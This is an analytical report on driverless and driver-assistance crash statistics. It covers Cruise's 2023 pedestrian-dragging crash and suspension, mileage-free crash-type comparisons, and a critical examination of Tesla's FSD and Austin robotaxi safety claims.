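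Suppose two methods monitor the same cars and each detects 10 crashes. If 5 crashes appear on both lists, each method is detecting about half of all crashes, and the true total is probably about 20. But if 8 crashes are really on both lists and the analysts match only 5, perhaps because the recorded times differ, the true total is probably 12 or 13 and the estimate of 20 is much too high.

In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) think the Michigan study may have counted some crashes twice, and they question its choice of the higher of two rates for crashes inside the city. Cruise developed the statistical model that combined the two sets of data, according to its *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*. Cruise therefore helped to set the standard it was judged by, and the model raised the human rate by 79% over what the larger fleet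 had recorded.

### From the fleet cut to the end of the service

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission approved paid driverless service for Cruise and Waymo across San Francisco at all hours. A week later, an emergency vehicle hit a Cruise car that had entered an intersection on a green light, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. Hull (2023) reported that the vehicle was a fire truck and that the Cruise passenger was injured. Cruise cars had also been blocking emergency crews and stopping in intersections. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The DMV had to ask because its only formal power was to suspend or revoke the whole permit, according to the California State Assembly paper.

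*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash of 2 October from reports by a law firm and engineers whom Cruise hired. A woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

The Cruise car had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. It accelerated while she crossed its lane because its software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. The software's forecasts for her path and the Nissan's were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility. She entered the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet ahead, 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking at that moment would have prevented the impact. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

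The car stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again, because the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before it detected a slipping wheel and stopped. If it hadn't detected the slip, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, after the car had started to pull over.

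Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The officials saw a video that ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again, according to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. According to Koopman, the law firm's report mentions internet problems during the meeting, and city officials did see the full video that day. But more than 100 Cruise employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by then, and nobody made sure the DMV knew about it.

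On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce. GM (2024) announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and resources required.

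The federal crash data were also affected, because Cruise left the dragging out of two of its reports under the Standing General Order. NHTSA learned of the omission only by watching video it had requested. Cruise later added details to four of its reports on other crashes. It agreed to pay $1.5 million and to start telling NHTSA regularly how many vehicles it was running and how far they drove, but by then it had lost its main driverless service.

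### What Cruise's crash rate had shown

Independent evidence on Cruise's crash rate existed before the suspension. Chen and Shladover combined mileage that companies reported to the Public Utilities Commission with state and federal crash reports. These are their rates for San Francisco, leaving out freeways:

| Fleet | Period | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers | 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
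| Automated test cars with safety monitors, four companies | 2020–2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | September 2022 to August 2023 | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | March 2022 to August 2023 | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | June 2022 to August 2023 | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

In this table, Cruise appears to crash about four times as often as human drivers, though Cruise's own comparison found that the same fleet had 65% fewer collisions. The Uber baseline is probably too low, since drivers don't report every scrape to the company, while Cruise had to report any contact. The Cruise rates may also be too high, because some crashes may have happened on miles missing from the table. The two Cruise rows add up to 727,000 miles, but Cruise said it had driven a million by February 2023.

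Comparing Cruise with Waymo avoids the first problem, because both companies had to report crashes under the same federal rule. Even by Cruise's own count of 36 collisions in a million miles, its rate was 2.6 times Waymo's rate in the table. If the two fleets had been equally good, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The periods differ, but both fleets were driving in the same city with little driverless experience.

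Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars, 38 of them in 2023. Newsio (2023) put Cruise and Waymo's combined driverless mileage at roughly 6 million in early September of that year. Even if Cruise drove all 6 million, its rate would be 6.8 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate in San Francisco in 2023 was 2.4, based on only six crashes.

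Teoh and colleagues judged the Cruise car to be the likely or possible main contributor in 9 of its 41 crashes (22%), compared with 10 of 64 (16%) for Waymo. Chance alone could easily explain that difference. The gap is far larger per mile, with Cruise having 1.5 such crashes per million miles (9 in 6 million) and Waymo 0.2, though Waymo's figure comes mostly from 2024. Side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's crashes and 17% of Waymo's.

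It is less clear whether Cruise was worse than human drivers, because Cruise never published its mileage in a form that can be matched to these crashes. At least 10 of its 41 crashes injured someone, and 2 more may have. If all 12 did, the rate over 6 million miles would be 2 injury crashes per million miles, about half the police-recorded rate of 3.98 for human drivers in San Francisco County. Over 3 million miles, it would be 4 per million, about the same as the human rate.

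Before October 2023, the record showed that Cruise's cars crashed more than Waymo's, but it could not show whether they injured people more often than human drivers did. No crash rate could have shown what the car would do with a person trapped underneath it. Koopman argues that a better warning was the cars' obstruction of emergency crews, which suggested that Cruise had removed its safety monitors too soon. Most of those incidents were not crashes, so a crash rate would not have included them.

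### Comparing crashes without mileage

Researchers can study the kinds of crashes a fleet has without knowing its mileage. Jang did this for every company that files federal reports, using 2,450 separate incidents from 2021 to August 2026. Jang used a language model to classify each crash narrative into one of the types that NHTSA uses in its national sample of police-reported crashes, and compared each type's share of driverless crashes with its share of human drivers' crashes.

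Because companies report many crashes too minor to reach police records, Jang used several definitions of a crash serious enough to count. Some required an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, and others relied on the language model's judgement of whether the crash was police-reportable. Jang accepted a difference only if it held under all of them. Two did:

| Crash type | Share of driverless crashes, relative to its share of human crashes |
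|---|---|
| Turning across another vehicle's path | 0.23 to 0.46 |
| Single vehicle | 0.19 to 0.56 |

The first type is typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic. Both findings agree with Waymo's mileage-based results, in which intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most.

The finding about single-vehicle crashes is firmer than the one about turns across traffic. Jang checked the language model's labels against other fields in the reports and found that it had labelled too many crashes as single-vehicle, so the true share is probably lower. The reports have no field for turns across traffic, so Jang counted every crash with another motor vehicle in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn, which gives an upper limit. The driverless share was still below the human share in the main comparisons, but it was higher than the human share once Jang reweighted the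 human crashes to match the conditions in which automated cars drive.

Some other differences disappeared on closer inspection. When any tow made a crash count as serious, serious crashes while reversing seemed ten times as common among driverless cars. But all of the driverless cars' reversing crashes had qualified only because the operator towed its own car. None remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

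Jang also compared how often cars strike and are struck in rear-end crashes. Human drivers do both equally often, a ratio of 1. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one case of hitting the vehicle ahead for every eight of being hit from behind. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval ran from zero to 0.45.

The ratio is a good measure of how rarely a fleet runs into others only if the fleet is hit from behind about as often as human drivers are. A fleet that brakes abruptly could be hit more often, which would lower the ratio without making the fleet any safer. This may have happened with Cruise. According to the California State Assembly paper, NHTSA investigated Cruise's cars for inappropriate hard braking after several rear-end collisions, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. Waymo's mileage-based record shows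 no sign that its cars are hit from behind more often than human drivers are.

The share of each type of crash in a fleet's record can't show how often the fleet crashes. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, including 20 during turns across traffic. Over the same distance, Fleet A has 50 crashes, including 5 during such turns, and Fleet B has 400, including 40. Turns across traffic account for 10% of crashes in both fleets, half the human share. But Fleet A has a quarter as many of these crashes as human drivers, while Fleet B has twice as many.

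We can also learn very little about newer operators from this study. The human data end in 2024, so Jang could compare only the 828 of the 2,450 incidents that happened up to that year, and only 576 of those were driverless. Waymo accounted for 79% of the 576, and nearly all the rest appear to be from Cruise, which has closed.

Companies also write the narratives, and their wording affected the results. Other fields in the reports showed the automated car striking the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model classified only 7 of them that way from the narratives. Jang therefore calculated the rear-end ratio from those other fields. Slanted wording can't affect that ratio, but it can still be wrong if companies leave out facts, as Cruise did in October 2023.

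### Zoox, the Chinese fleets and driverless trucks

The federal crash files cover Zoox's cars nationwide, including in Las Vegas, where it carries passengers, but California's test mileage covers only that state. Teoh and colleagues had 53 Zoox crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged 10 of them possibly police-reportable. None of the 10 involved a driverless car, so they show little about how the cars perform without a safety monitor.

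Even matching crash and mileage figures would not yet support many conclusions. Zoox's last disengagement report implies about 1.2 million test miles in California in 2025. Human drivers in the cities Teoh and colleagues studied would have had about five police-reported crashes over that distance, so Zoox could show a clear advantage only if it had one crash or none.

The Chinese companies Baidu (which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service), Pony.ai and WeRide do most of their driving in China, where the Standing General Order does not apply, so neither Teoh and colleagues nor Jang could count their crashes there. The driverless mileage and safety results these companies announce for China are their own claims, which nobody can check against the American records.

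Pony.ai's American record is short and comes from testing in California. In October 2021 one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV withdrew the company's permit. The California State Assembly paper traces the crash to tiny rounding errors that could register as a location error in one of the car's self-checks. The system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles. It later regained permission to test with safety monitors, but has since moved its operations out of California. As with Cruise, investigators learned more from one crash than they could have from the fleet's crash rate.

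Driverless trucks need a different human baseline from Waymo's cars. Aurora, which began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025, drives mainly on freeways, which the human baselines used for Waymo exclude. A fair comparison would need crash rates for human truck drivers on similar routes, Aurora's mileage, and a full list of its crashes, including those the company blames on others.

California's April 2026 rules will produce some of this information, because they allow heavy driverless trucks for the first time and the new mileage reports cover them too. A truck company must drive 500,000 miles with a safety monitor before driverless testing, and another 500,000 without one before commercial service. At least 100,000 miles of each 500,000 must be driven in California. For ordinary cars, the minimum is 50,000 miles with a safety monitor.

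These distances are long enough to expose frequent faults, but much too short to measure the rate of serious crashes. At the national death rate RAND used, human drivers would average about 0.005 deaths in 500,000 miles. A truck fleet could be 20 times as deadly and still have about a 90% chance of completing its driverless test miles without killing anyone.

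## Tesla's supervised driver assistance

Unlike most operators, Tesla publishes mileage, which allows crash rates to be calculated. By February 2026, owners had driven 8.2 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its most advanced driver assistance, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). That is about 30 times Waymo's driverless total, but a human driver had to supervise every mile. Tesla advertises a seven- to ninefold safety advantage over the average American driver, but its most detailed data suggest a twofold advantage over people driving Teslas on the same types of road. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that twofold advantage comes from the software.

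Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are both Level 2 systems. Autopilot, the older one, steers and controls speed, mostly on freeways. FSD also makes turns, responds to traffic lights and follows a route through city streets.

### The Autopilot figures, 2018 to 2025

Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for Autopilot in 2018. The figures below come from two InsideEVs articles, including *Tesla Q2 Vehicle Safety Report Provides Updated Autopilot & Fire Data*, and from Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*.

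| Quarter | Miles per crash, Autopilot on | Miles per crash, Autopilot off |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2018 | 3.35 million | 1.92 million |
| Q2 2019 | 3.27 million | 2.19 million with active safety features, 1.41 million without |
| Q1 2024 | 7.63 million | 955,000 |
| Q1 2025 | 7.44 million | 1.51 million |
| Q3 2025 | 6.36 million | 993,000 |

The crash rate with Autopilot on fell by 56% between late 2018 and early 2024, then rose by 11% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. The last column gives reason to distrust the whole series. It shows the crash rate of Tesla drivers falling by 37% between early 2024 and early 2025, then rising almost all the way back within six months. Tesla probably changed what it counted, because its drivers' actual risk of crashing can't have changed that much so quickly.

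The reports also left out crash severity, driving conditions and all FSD data, as InsideEVs pointed out. Tesla gave an FSD figure in an annual report in 2023. According to The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023), the rate was 0.31 crashes per million miles off highways, compared with 1.53 for the average American vehicle on all roads.

Noah Goodall, a civil engineer, reweighted the early quarterly figures by road type and driver age. Adjusting for road type removed most of Autopilot's apparent advantage over manually driven Teslas, and also adjusting for age removed the rest.

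In 2025, Tesla's manually driven cars with active safety features had 58% fewer airbag crashes per mile on freeways than on all roads combined. At those rates, Autopilot would have appeared to cut crashes by 58% if people had used it only on freeways, even if it made no difference to their safety. Tesla reported an advantage of only 33% for Autopilot in the second quarter of 2019.

### The November 2025 report

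In November 2025, Tesla published a much more detailed report on FSD. Waymo's co-chief executive had called on companies to release more data a few weeks earlier, according to O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. The new report separates freeways, which Tesla calls highways, from other roads, and it defines two kinds of collision:

| Type | Definition |
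|---|---|
| Major | An airbag or another single-use restraint deploys |
| Minor | The car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, but no such restraint deploys |

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, whoever caused the crash.

Tesla reported 715 major collisions in 3.6 billion FSD miles in North America, or one every 5.11 million miles, compared with a US average of one every 699,000 (counts from Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims*, 2025). Off freeways, it reported one every 2.9 million miles, compared with a US average of one every 505,000. In February 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million. Electrek found the same figure on Tesla's page that spring.

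Between November and February, FSD's advantage over the US average grew from 7.3-fold to 8-fold. About 60% of that growth came from Tesla lowering its figure for the US average to 660,000 miles per collision. FSD's own crash rate fell by less than 4%, which chance could easily explain.

Tesla calculates the US average by dividing national mileage by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. The federal sample it uses has no matching split by road type and no equivalent of a minor collision, so Tesla estimates both from ratios in its own manually driven cars. For example, if those cars have three times as many major collisions per mile off freeways as on them, Tesla assumes the same ratio for all American vehicles. It estimates the "US average" for minor collisions the same way, without national data on minor collisions.

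### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla argues that the fairest comparison is with its own cars when people drive them manually. The best data for this are in Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission seeking European approval for FSD. It covers January to October 2025 and only includes FSD driving in cars with Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, worked with Tesla on checking the data. These are the North American rates of major collisions per million miles:

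| Road type | FSD | Manual, with active safety features | Manual, without them | FSD's reduction against manual with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.643 | 45% |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 1.390 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 1.483 | 50% |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | 2.058 | 40% |

Arterials carry through traffic, while urban collectors link neighbourhoods and include busy downtown streets.

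Across all roads, FSD's rate of major collisions was 61% below that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But 63% of FSD's miles were on freeways, compared with 46% of the manual miles. At the manual rate for each road type, FSD's 1.91 billion miles would have included about 753 major collisions. FSD had 382, or 49% fewer. The difference in road types accounts for a fifth of the apparent reduction.

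The European results are based on far fewer crashes. Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles there with no collision that Tesla attributed to FSD's performance, but at the North American FSD rate, that distance would produce only about 0.16 major collisions on average. Webull, relaying a Reuters report from September 2026, gives 12 collisions for European customers using FSD and 627 for people driving manually. Manual driving had 4.1 times as many collisions per kilometre as FSD, but with only 12 FSD collisions, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 8. According to EVwire, the measured ratio was 5.2 when the fleet had driven 65 million kilometres rather than 102 million, and chance could account for that change.

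### What else could explain the advantage

The age of the cars has a large effect on the comparison with the US average. The average American vehicle is over 12 years old, and Tesla uses its early cars without active safety features as a stand-in for it. At the collision rate of those early cars, FSD's 2025 mileage would have produced about 1,850 major collisions, nearly 2.5 times the 753 expected from Teslas with active safety features. Some of that gap may come from differences between the owners. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* describes the same problem in the November 2025 freeway figures, where FSD looks 5.9 times safer than the average vehicle but only 1.8 times safer than a manually driven Tesla with active safety features.

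Tesla also inflates its claim by comparing unlike crashes. Its FSD count includes only crashes in which a restraint deployed, while the US average also includes milder crashes in which a car was towed. Tesla chose the tow-away sample because most police-reported crashes cause only property damage, so the broader police data would have been an even worse match. But federal data also have a category for airbag crashes, which would have been a closer match.

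Reuters found that Tesla's figures overstated safety by a factor of about three, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*. If the error is entirely in the US average, the corrected average is about 2 million miles per major collision. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features average 2.2 million miles per major collision, so most of their advertised advantage would disappear even before adjusting for road type.

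Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids both problems, but the drivers may still differ. People who pay for FSD may be older or more careful, or may live where the roads are better. They also choose when to turn it on. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet figures don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Koopman points to reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which leaves a person to drive some of the riskiest miles.

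Tesla's study of lane changes suggests that this selection matters. Its manual group included only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD, so the cars and owners were well matched. On freeways, FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes, while manual drivers had 528 in 106 million. FSD's rate was 99% lower, compared with 52% lower for freeway driving as a whole. Better software could explain part of the difference, but drivers may also make the difficult lane changes themselves or take over when one starts to go wrong.

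Tesla counts a crash in FSD's record only if FSD was active within five seconds before impact. If FSD drifts into the wrong lane and the driver takes control seven seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual. The federal reporting order would include that crash because it uses a 30-second window. Koopman argues that drivers can need much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger.

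The size of this effect is unknown, but it seems unlikely to erase FSD's advantage. About 350 crashes in the manual record would have to belong to FSD, almost as many as the 382 Tesla attributed to it. Moving 100 crashes, however, would reduce the advantage from 49% to about 35%.

Some crashes may be missing from both records. Tesla relies on automatic reports from its cars, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which the company said it received no data because the damage was so severe. Missing crashes make Teslas look better against the US average, but they should distort the comparison between FSD and manual driving less, since a violent crash can destroy the transmitter in either case.

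Goodall told The Verge that FSD seemed on the surface to be "performing fairly well", but that he had little faith in the numbers because of Tesla's past deceptions.

### When the overall rate rises but the driving doesn't change

In Tesla's data, FSD's rate of major collisions off freeways fell by 41% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, from 0.575 to 0.340 per million miles. On freeways it rose from 0.101 to 0.118, which could be chance. The overall rate fell by only 20%, partly because owners had begun to use FSD more in cities. Tesla attributes the increase in city use to version 13, released at the end of 2024.

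The shift continued. The share of FSD miles driven off freeways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report, according to Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, an article in a newsletter critical of the company. This change alone can make the overall crash rate rise. The overall rate is

(freeway share × freeway rate) + (other share × rate on other roads)

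Suppose both rates stay at their 2025 levels:

| Share of miles off freeways | Calculation | Major collisions per million miles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.64 × 0.118 + 0.36 × 0.340 | 0.198 | 5.05 million |
| 42% | 0.58 × 0.118 + 0.42 × 0.340 | 0.211 | 4.73 million |

The overall rate rises by about 7%, although FSD is exactly as safe as before on each type of road. For the overall rate to stay level, the rates on both types of road would have to fall by about 6%. If owners moved back to freeways, the overall rate would fall, and FSD would look safer without having improved.

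Motorhead says that miles per collision have fallen in both the federal data and Tesla's own reports. The change in the mix of roads must account for part of any decline in the overall figure, but a decline larger than about 7% would need another explanation, such as worse software, less attentive drivers or harder routes within each road type.

### Federal crash reports and the deaths in July 2026

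*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's monthly count of reported driver-assistance crashes rose from 135 in March 2026 to 236 in July, the highest on record. In the first nine months of 2026, Motorhead counted 414 crashes with airbag deployments off freeways, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on freeways, up 160%. These totals include Autopilot as well as FSD.

Electrek reports that FSD's daily mileage grew from 14 million miles at the start of 2026 to 29 million in late April, so crash counts could have doubled without any change in the crash rate. Tesla files about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, but Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, acknowledges that this doesn't necessarily mean worse performance, because Tesla probably has the most miles.

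Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people. In one, a Tesla turning left in Maryland failed to yield to a motorcycle, killing both people on it and a passenger in the car. Tesla's report lists driver assistance as engaged. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further cases identified in November.

At its late-April pace, FSD would have covered about 900 million miles in July. The national death rate that RAND used would give about ten deaths over that distance. This comparison is rough because some FSD miles were outside the United States and the seven deaths may include crashes on Autopilot. Still, a record month of deaths doesn't establish that the system is more dangerous than ordinary driving. The comparison doesn't show that the system is safer either, because Teslas are newer than most cars and FSD is used mostly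 on freeways.

Tesla could resolve much of this uncertainty, but it publishes no separate death rate for FSD. It also redacts the narrative, software version and operating conditions in nearly all of its federal reports, so Lambert had to match crashes to police and news accounts by time, place and vehicle. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

### The senators' letter and NHTSA's investigations

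On 16 June 2026, after the Reuters investigation, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's safety claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). In their letter, they objected to the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes, the comparison with older cars, the five-second window and the gaps in automatic reporting. Tesla executives had told investors and the public that cars using FSD were "10x safer".

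The senators asked whether NHTSA had tested these claims or requested the data behind them, and why it lets Tesla redact so much. They set a deadline of 6 July for answers. They also want companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and dangerous incidents that don't end in a crash. The month before, NHTSA had declined to require companies to report mileage.

Tesla defends its method by saying that the US average is only supporting evidence. It says the comparison with manually driven Teslas is the most direct and makes FSD's benefit "clear and undeniable". Comparing Teslas with Teslas addresses the objections about older cars and tow-aways, but not those about the five-second window or drivers choosing when to use the system. It also doesn't justify the advertised multiples, which come from the weaker comparison with the US average.

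The letter also cites former Tesla employees who labelled driving videos to train the software. Seven of them told Reuters they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, according to Carrier Management (2026). Their accounts show that serious failures occur but not how often, because reviewing footage of failures gives a poor sense of how many miles pass without one.

NHTSA is examining specific faults rather than the overall crash rate. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into about 2.88 million Teslas with FSD, after reports of cars running red lights and entering lanes for oncoming traffic (Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026)). Koopman describes a separate investigation into whether Tesla had reported crashes properly, and notes that FSD had already been recalled for dangerous driving. A low overall crash rate wouldn't settle these cases, because a car that usually drives well can still have a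 defect that makes it run red lights.

### What insurers and IIHS have found

IIHS regards partial automation as a convenience rather than a safety feature. In 2024, the institute and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW systems that found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking. The Nissan and BMW systems mainly keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, so the results may not apply to FSD on city streets.

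Koopman also points to Tesla's lacklustre insurance record for injury and medical claims. This is useful evidence against the idea that Teslas are exceptionally safe, but it is little help in judging FSD. In Tesla's 2025 data, Hardware 4 cars using FSD accounted for only about 7% of North American miles. Even if FSD halved the crash rate on those miles, total crashes would fall by only about 3%. Differences between owners, cars and places could easily hide an effect that small. To measure that effect, insurers would need to know whether FSD was on in the crash behind each claim, and how far each customer had driven with it.

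Other car makers' claims are also hard to compare with Tesla's. General Motors' claim for its Super Cruise system covers only crashes for which the system was at fault, while Tesla counts collisions regardless of fault. GM reports no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles. At FSD's freeway rate, there would be about 82 major collisions over that distance.

### Whether the software or the driver is improving

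For crashes that begin with a software error, the rate depends on two things:

crash rate = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver fails to catch

Suppose the software makes 50 errors per million miles that would each cause a major collision if the driver didn't intervene, and drivers miss 0.4% of them. That gives 0.2 major collisions per million miles, about FSD's 2025 rate. If an update halves the errors but drivers grow complacent and miss 0.8%, the rate stays at 0.2. If the software doesn't change but a better warning system cuts the share that drivers miss to 0.2%, the rate falls to 0.1. Without a driver, the original software would have 50 major collisions per million miles.

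Tesla attributes FSD's safety to the software, the driver and the monitoring system together. It argues that FSD shouldn't be judged only by how well it performs manoeuvres, because supervision is part of the design. That is reasonable for a system sold as driver assistance, but it also means the collision rates can't measure how safe the software would be on its own.

The 41% fall in crash rate on non-freeway roads is still good evidence that the combination of driver and software improved. Crash rates for manually driven Teslas with active safety features fell by no more than 10% on any road type, so safer roads are an unlikely explanation. Tesla also says drivers disengaged FSD less often over the same period. If drivers intervened less and still crashed less, better software is the most likely reason. Some of the fall could also come from drivers using FSD on easier streets or getting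 better at recognising when they need to intervene.

Driver behaviour may have helped in other ways. In Tesla's data, the cabin camera detected 67% fewer signs of fatigue per mile on freeways with FSD on than during manual driving. If FSD makes driving less tiring, drivers may be better at catching its mistakes. But people may use FSD and drive manually on different kinds of trips, and a driver who looks alert may still be slow to notice that the car is about to make a mistake.

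To separate improvements in the software from improvements in the driver, Tesla would have to publish takeovers by software version and road type, with an estimate of what would have happened without each one. California's disengagement reports showed how much judgement even a simple count of takeovers requires. Tesla could reconstruct many takeovers in simulation, but outsiders would need the recordings to check the results.

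## Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of FSD with no owner at the wheel, so their crashes should be better evidence about the software than crashes of customers' cars. In February 2026, *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported that they were crashing nearly four times as often as human drivers. The figure came from 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, and it compared different kinds of crashes. For crashes serious enough to involve the police, Tesla's rate was probably between one and two times the human rate, but 14 crashes are too few to rule out a rate well outside that range.

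### Crashes and miles since June 2025

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor (Claims Journal, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Tesla began removing the monitors from a few cars in January 2026, started driverless rides in Dallas and Houston in April, and added Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. In early September it launched the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel, in Austin. Federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's certification of the car a day later (Condon, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*, 2026).

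| Crashes up to | Total reported | Miles | Who supplied the mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 9 | 500,000, later revised to 700,000 | Electrek, from a Tesla chart |
| Mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | Electrek, by extrapolation |
| March 2026 | 17 | Chart only | Tesla |
| Mid-June 2026 | 22 | Over 380,000 driverless, announced in July | Tesla |
| September 2026 | 43, of which 24 driverless | Nearly 2 million driverless | Motorhead |

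Tesla's quarterly updates, such as the *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), show the fleet's total miles on a chart without exact figures. Electrek read 500,000 miles off the chart in *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, and 700,000 for the same month in a later article. Tesla said in late January that the total had passed 600,000, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026). Fourteen crashes would mean 23 per million miles if the true total was close to 600,000, compared with 17.5 at 800,000.

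The chart also includes only paid miles. At least seven of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger on board, when the car was probably not earning a fare. Dividing all 14 crashes by paid miles therefore probably overstates the crash rate.

The estimated crash rate may instead be too low. Tesla also sells robotaxi rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a human driver supervises FSD, and the chart doesn't separate the two places. In January, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the two areas had 500 cars combined. Electrek counted about 42 active cars in Austin the next month. If the chart includes the Bay Area, Austin's cars could have driven far fewer than 800,000 miles, and their crash rate could be much higher.

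### Testing the "four times" claim

The claim came from Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* (2026). Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's safety report, the average American driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis' rate is about four times as high. Allowing only for chance, Tesla's rate of 17.5 crashes per million miles could plausibly be as low as about 10 or as high as 29, but even the low end is more than twice the human rate of 4.4.

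The larger problem is that the human and robotaxi figures count different kinds of crashes. Tesla's definition of a minor collision requires a speed change of at least 5 mph, but its robotaxi reports include a tyre touching a kerb at 2 mph and a pedicab clipping the mirror of a stopped car. Judging by the speeds and descriptions, perhaps four of the 14 crashes could have met the definition. That would be 5 per million miles (range 1.4 to 12.8), close to the human figure, which is itself only Tesla's estimate.

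Electrek also compared the fleet with a national average of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which made Tesla's rate look more than eight times as high. That average counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles, includes freeways, and leaves out everything the police never hear about. Correcting these one at a time changes the result a great deal:

| Comparison | Tesla, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio |
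|---|---|---|---|
| All Tesla reports against US police-reported crashes | 17.5 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Against US vehicles in police-reported crashes | 17.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Against the same on ordinary streets in four urban areas | 17.5 | 4.06 | 4.3 |
| Counting only 22% of Tesla's reports | 3.9 | 4.06 | 0.9 |

Teoh and colleagues judged 22% of other fleets' crashes to be police-reportable. Applying that share to Tesla's crashes leaves about three. The human rate for Austin in their study was about 3.5 per million miles, so human drivers would have had about 2.8 crashes over the same distance. But a count of three is compatible with a true rate from 0.8 to 11 per million miles.

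The police-reportable share may also be too low for Tesla, because it comes from reports filed before NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, the month Tesla's service began. The new rule leaves out many mild crashes, so serious ones make up a larger share of the remaining reports. If the rule had removed half of the old reports, none of them police-reportable, the share would have been 44% and Tesla's rate about 7.7 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate.

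Tesla's individual crash reports support a figure in between. Two of the 14 crashes injured someone. In three more, a car, an SUV or a bus hit the Tesla. Tesla would generally have had to report these three only if the damage exceeded $1,000, the same threshold Texas uses for police reports. Those five crashes give a rate of about 6 per million miles. Drivers who crashed at the same rate as Austin's human drivers would have five or more crashes over that distance about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the robotaxis were worse.

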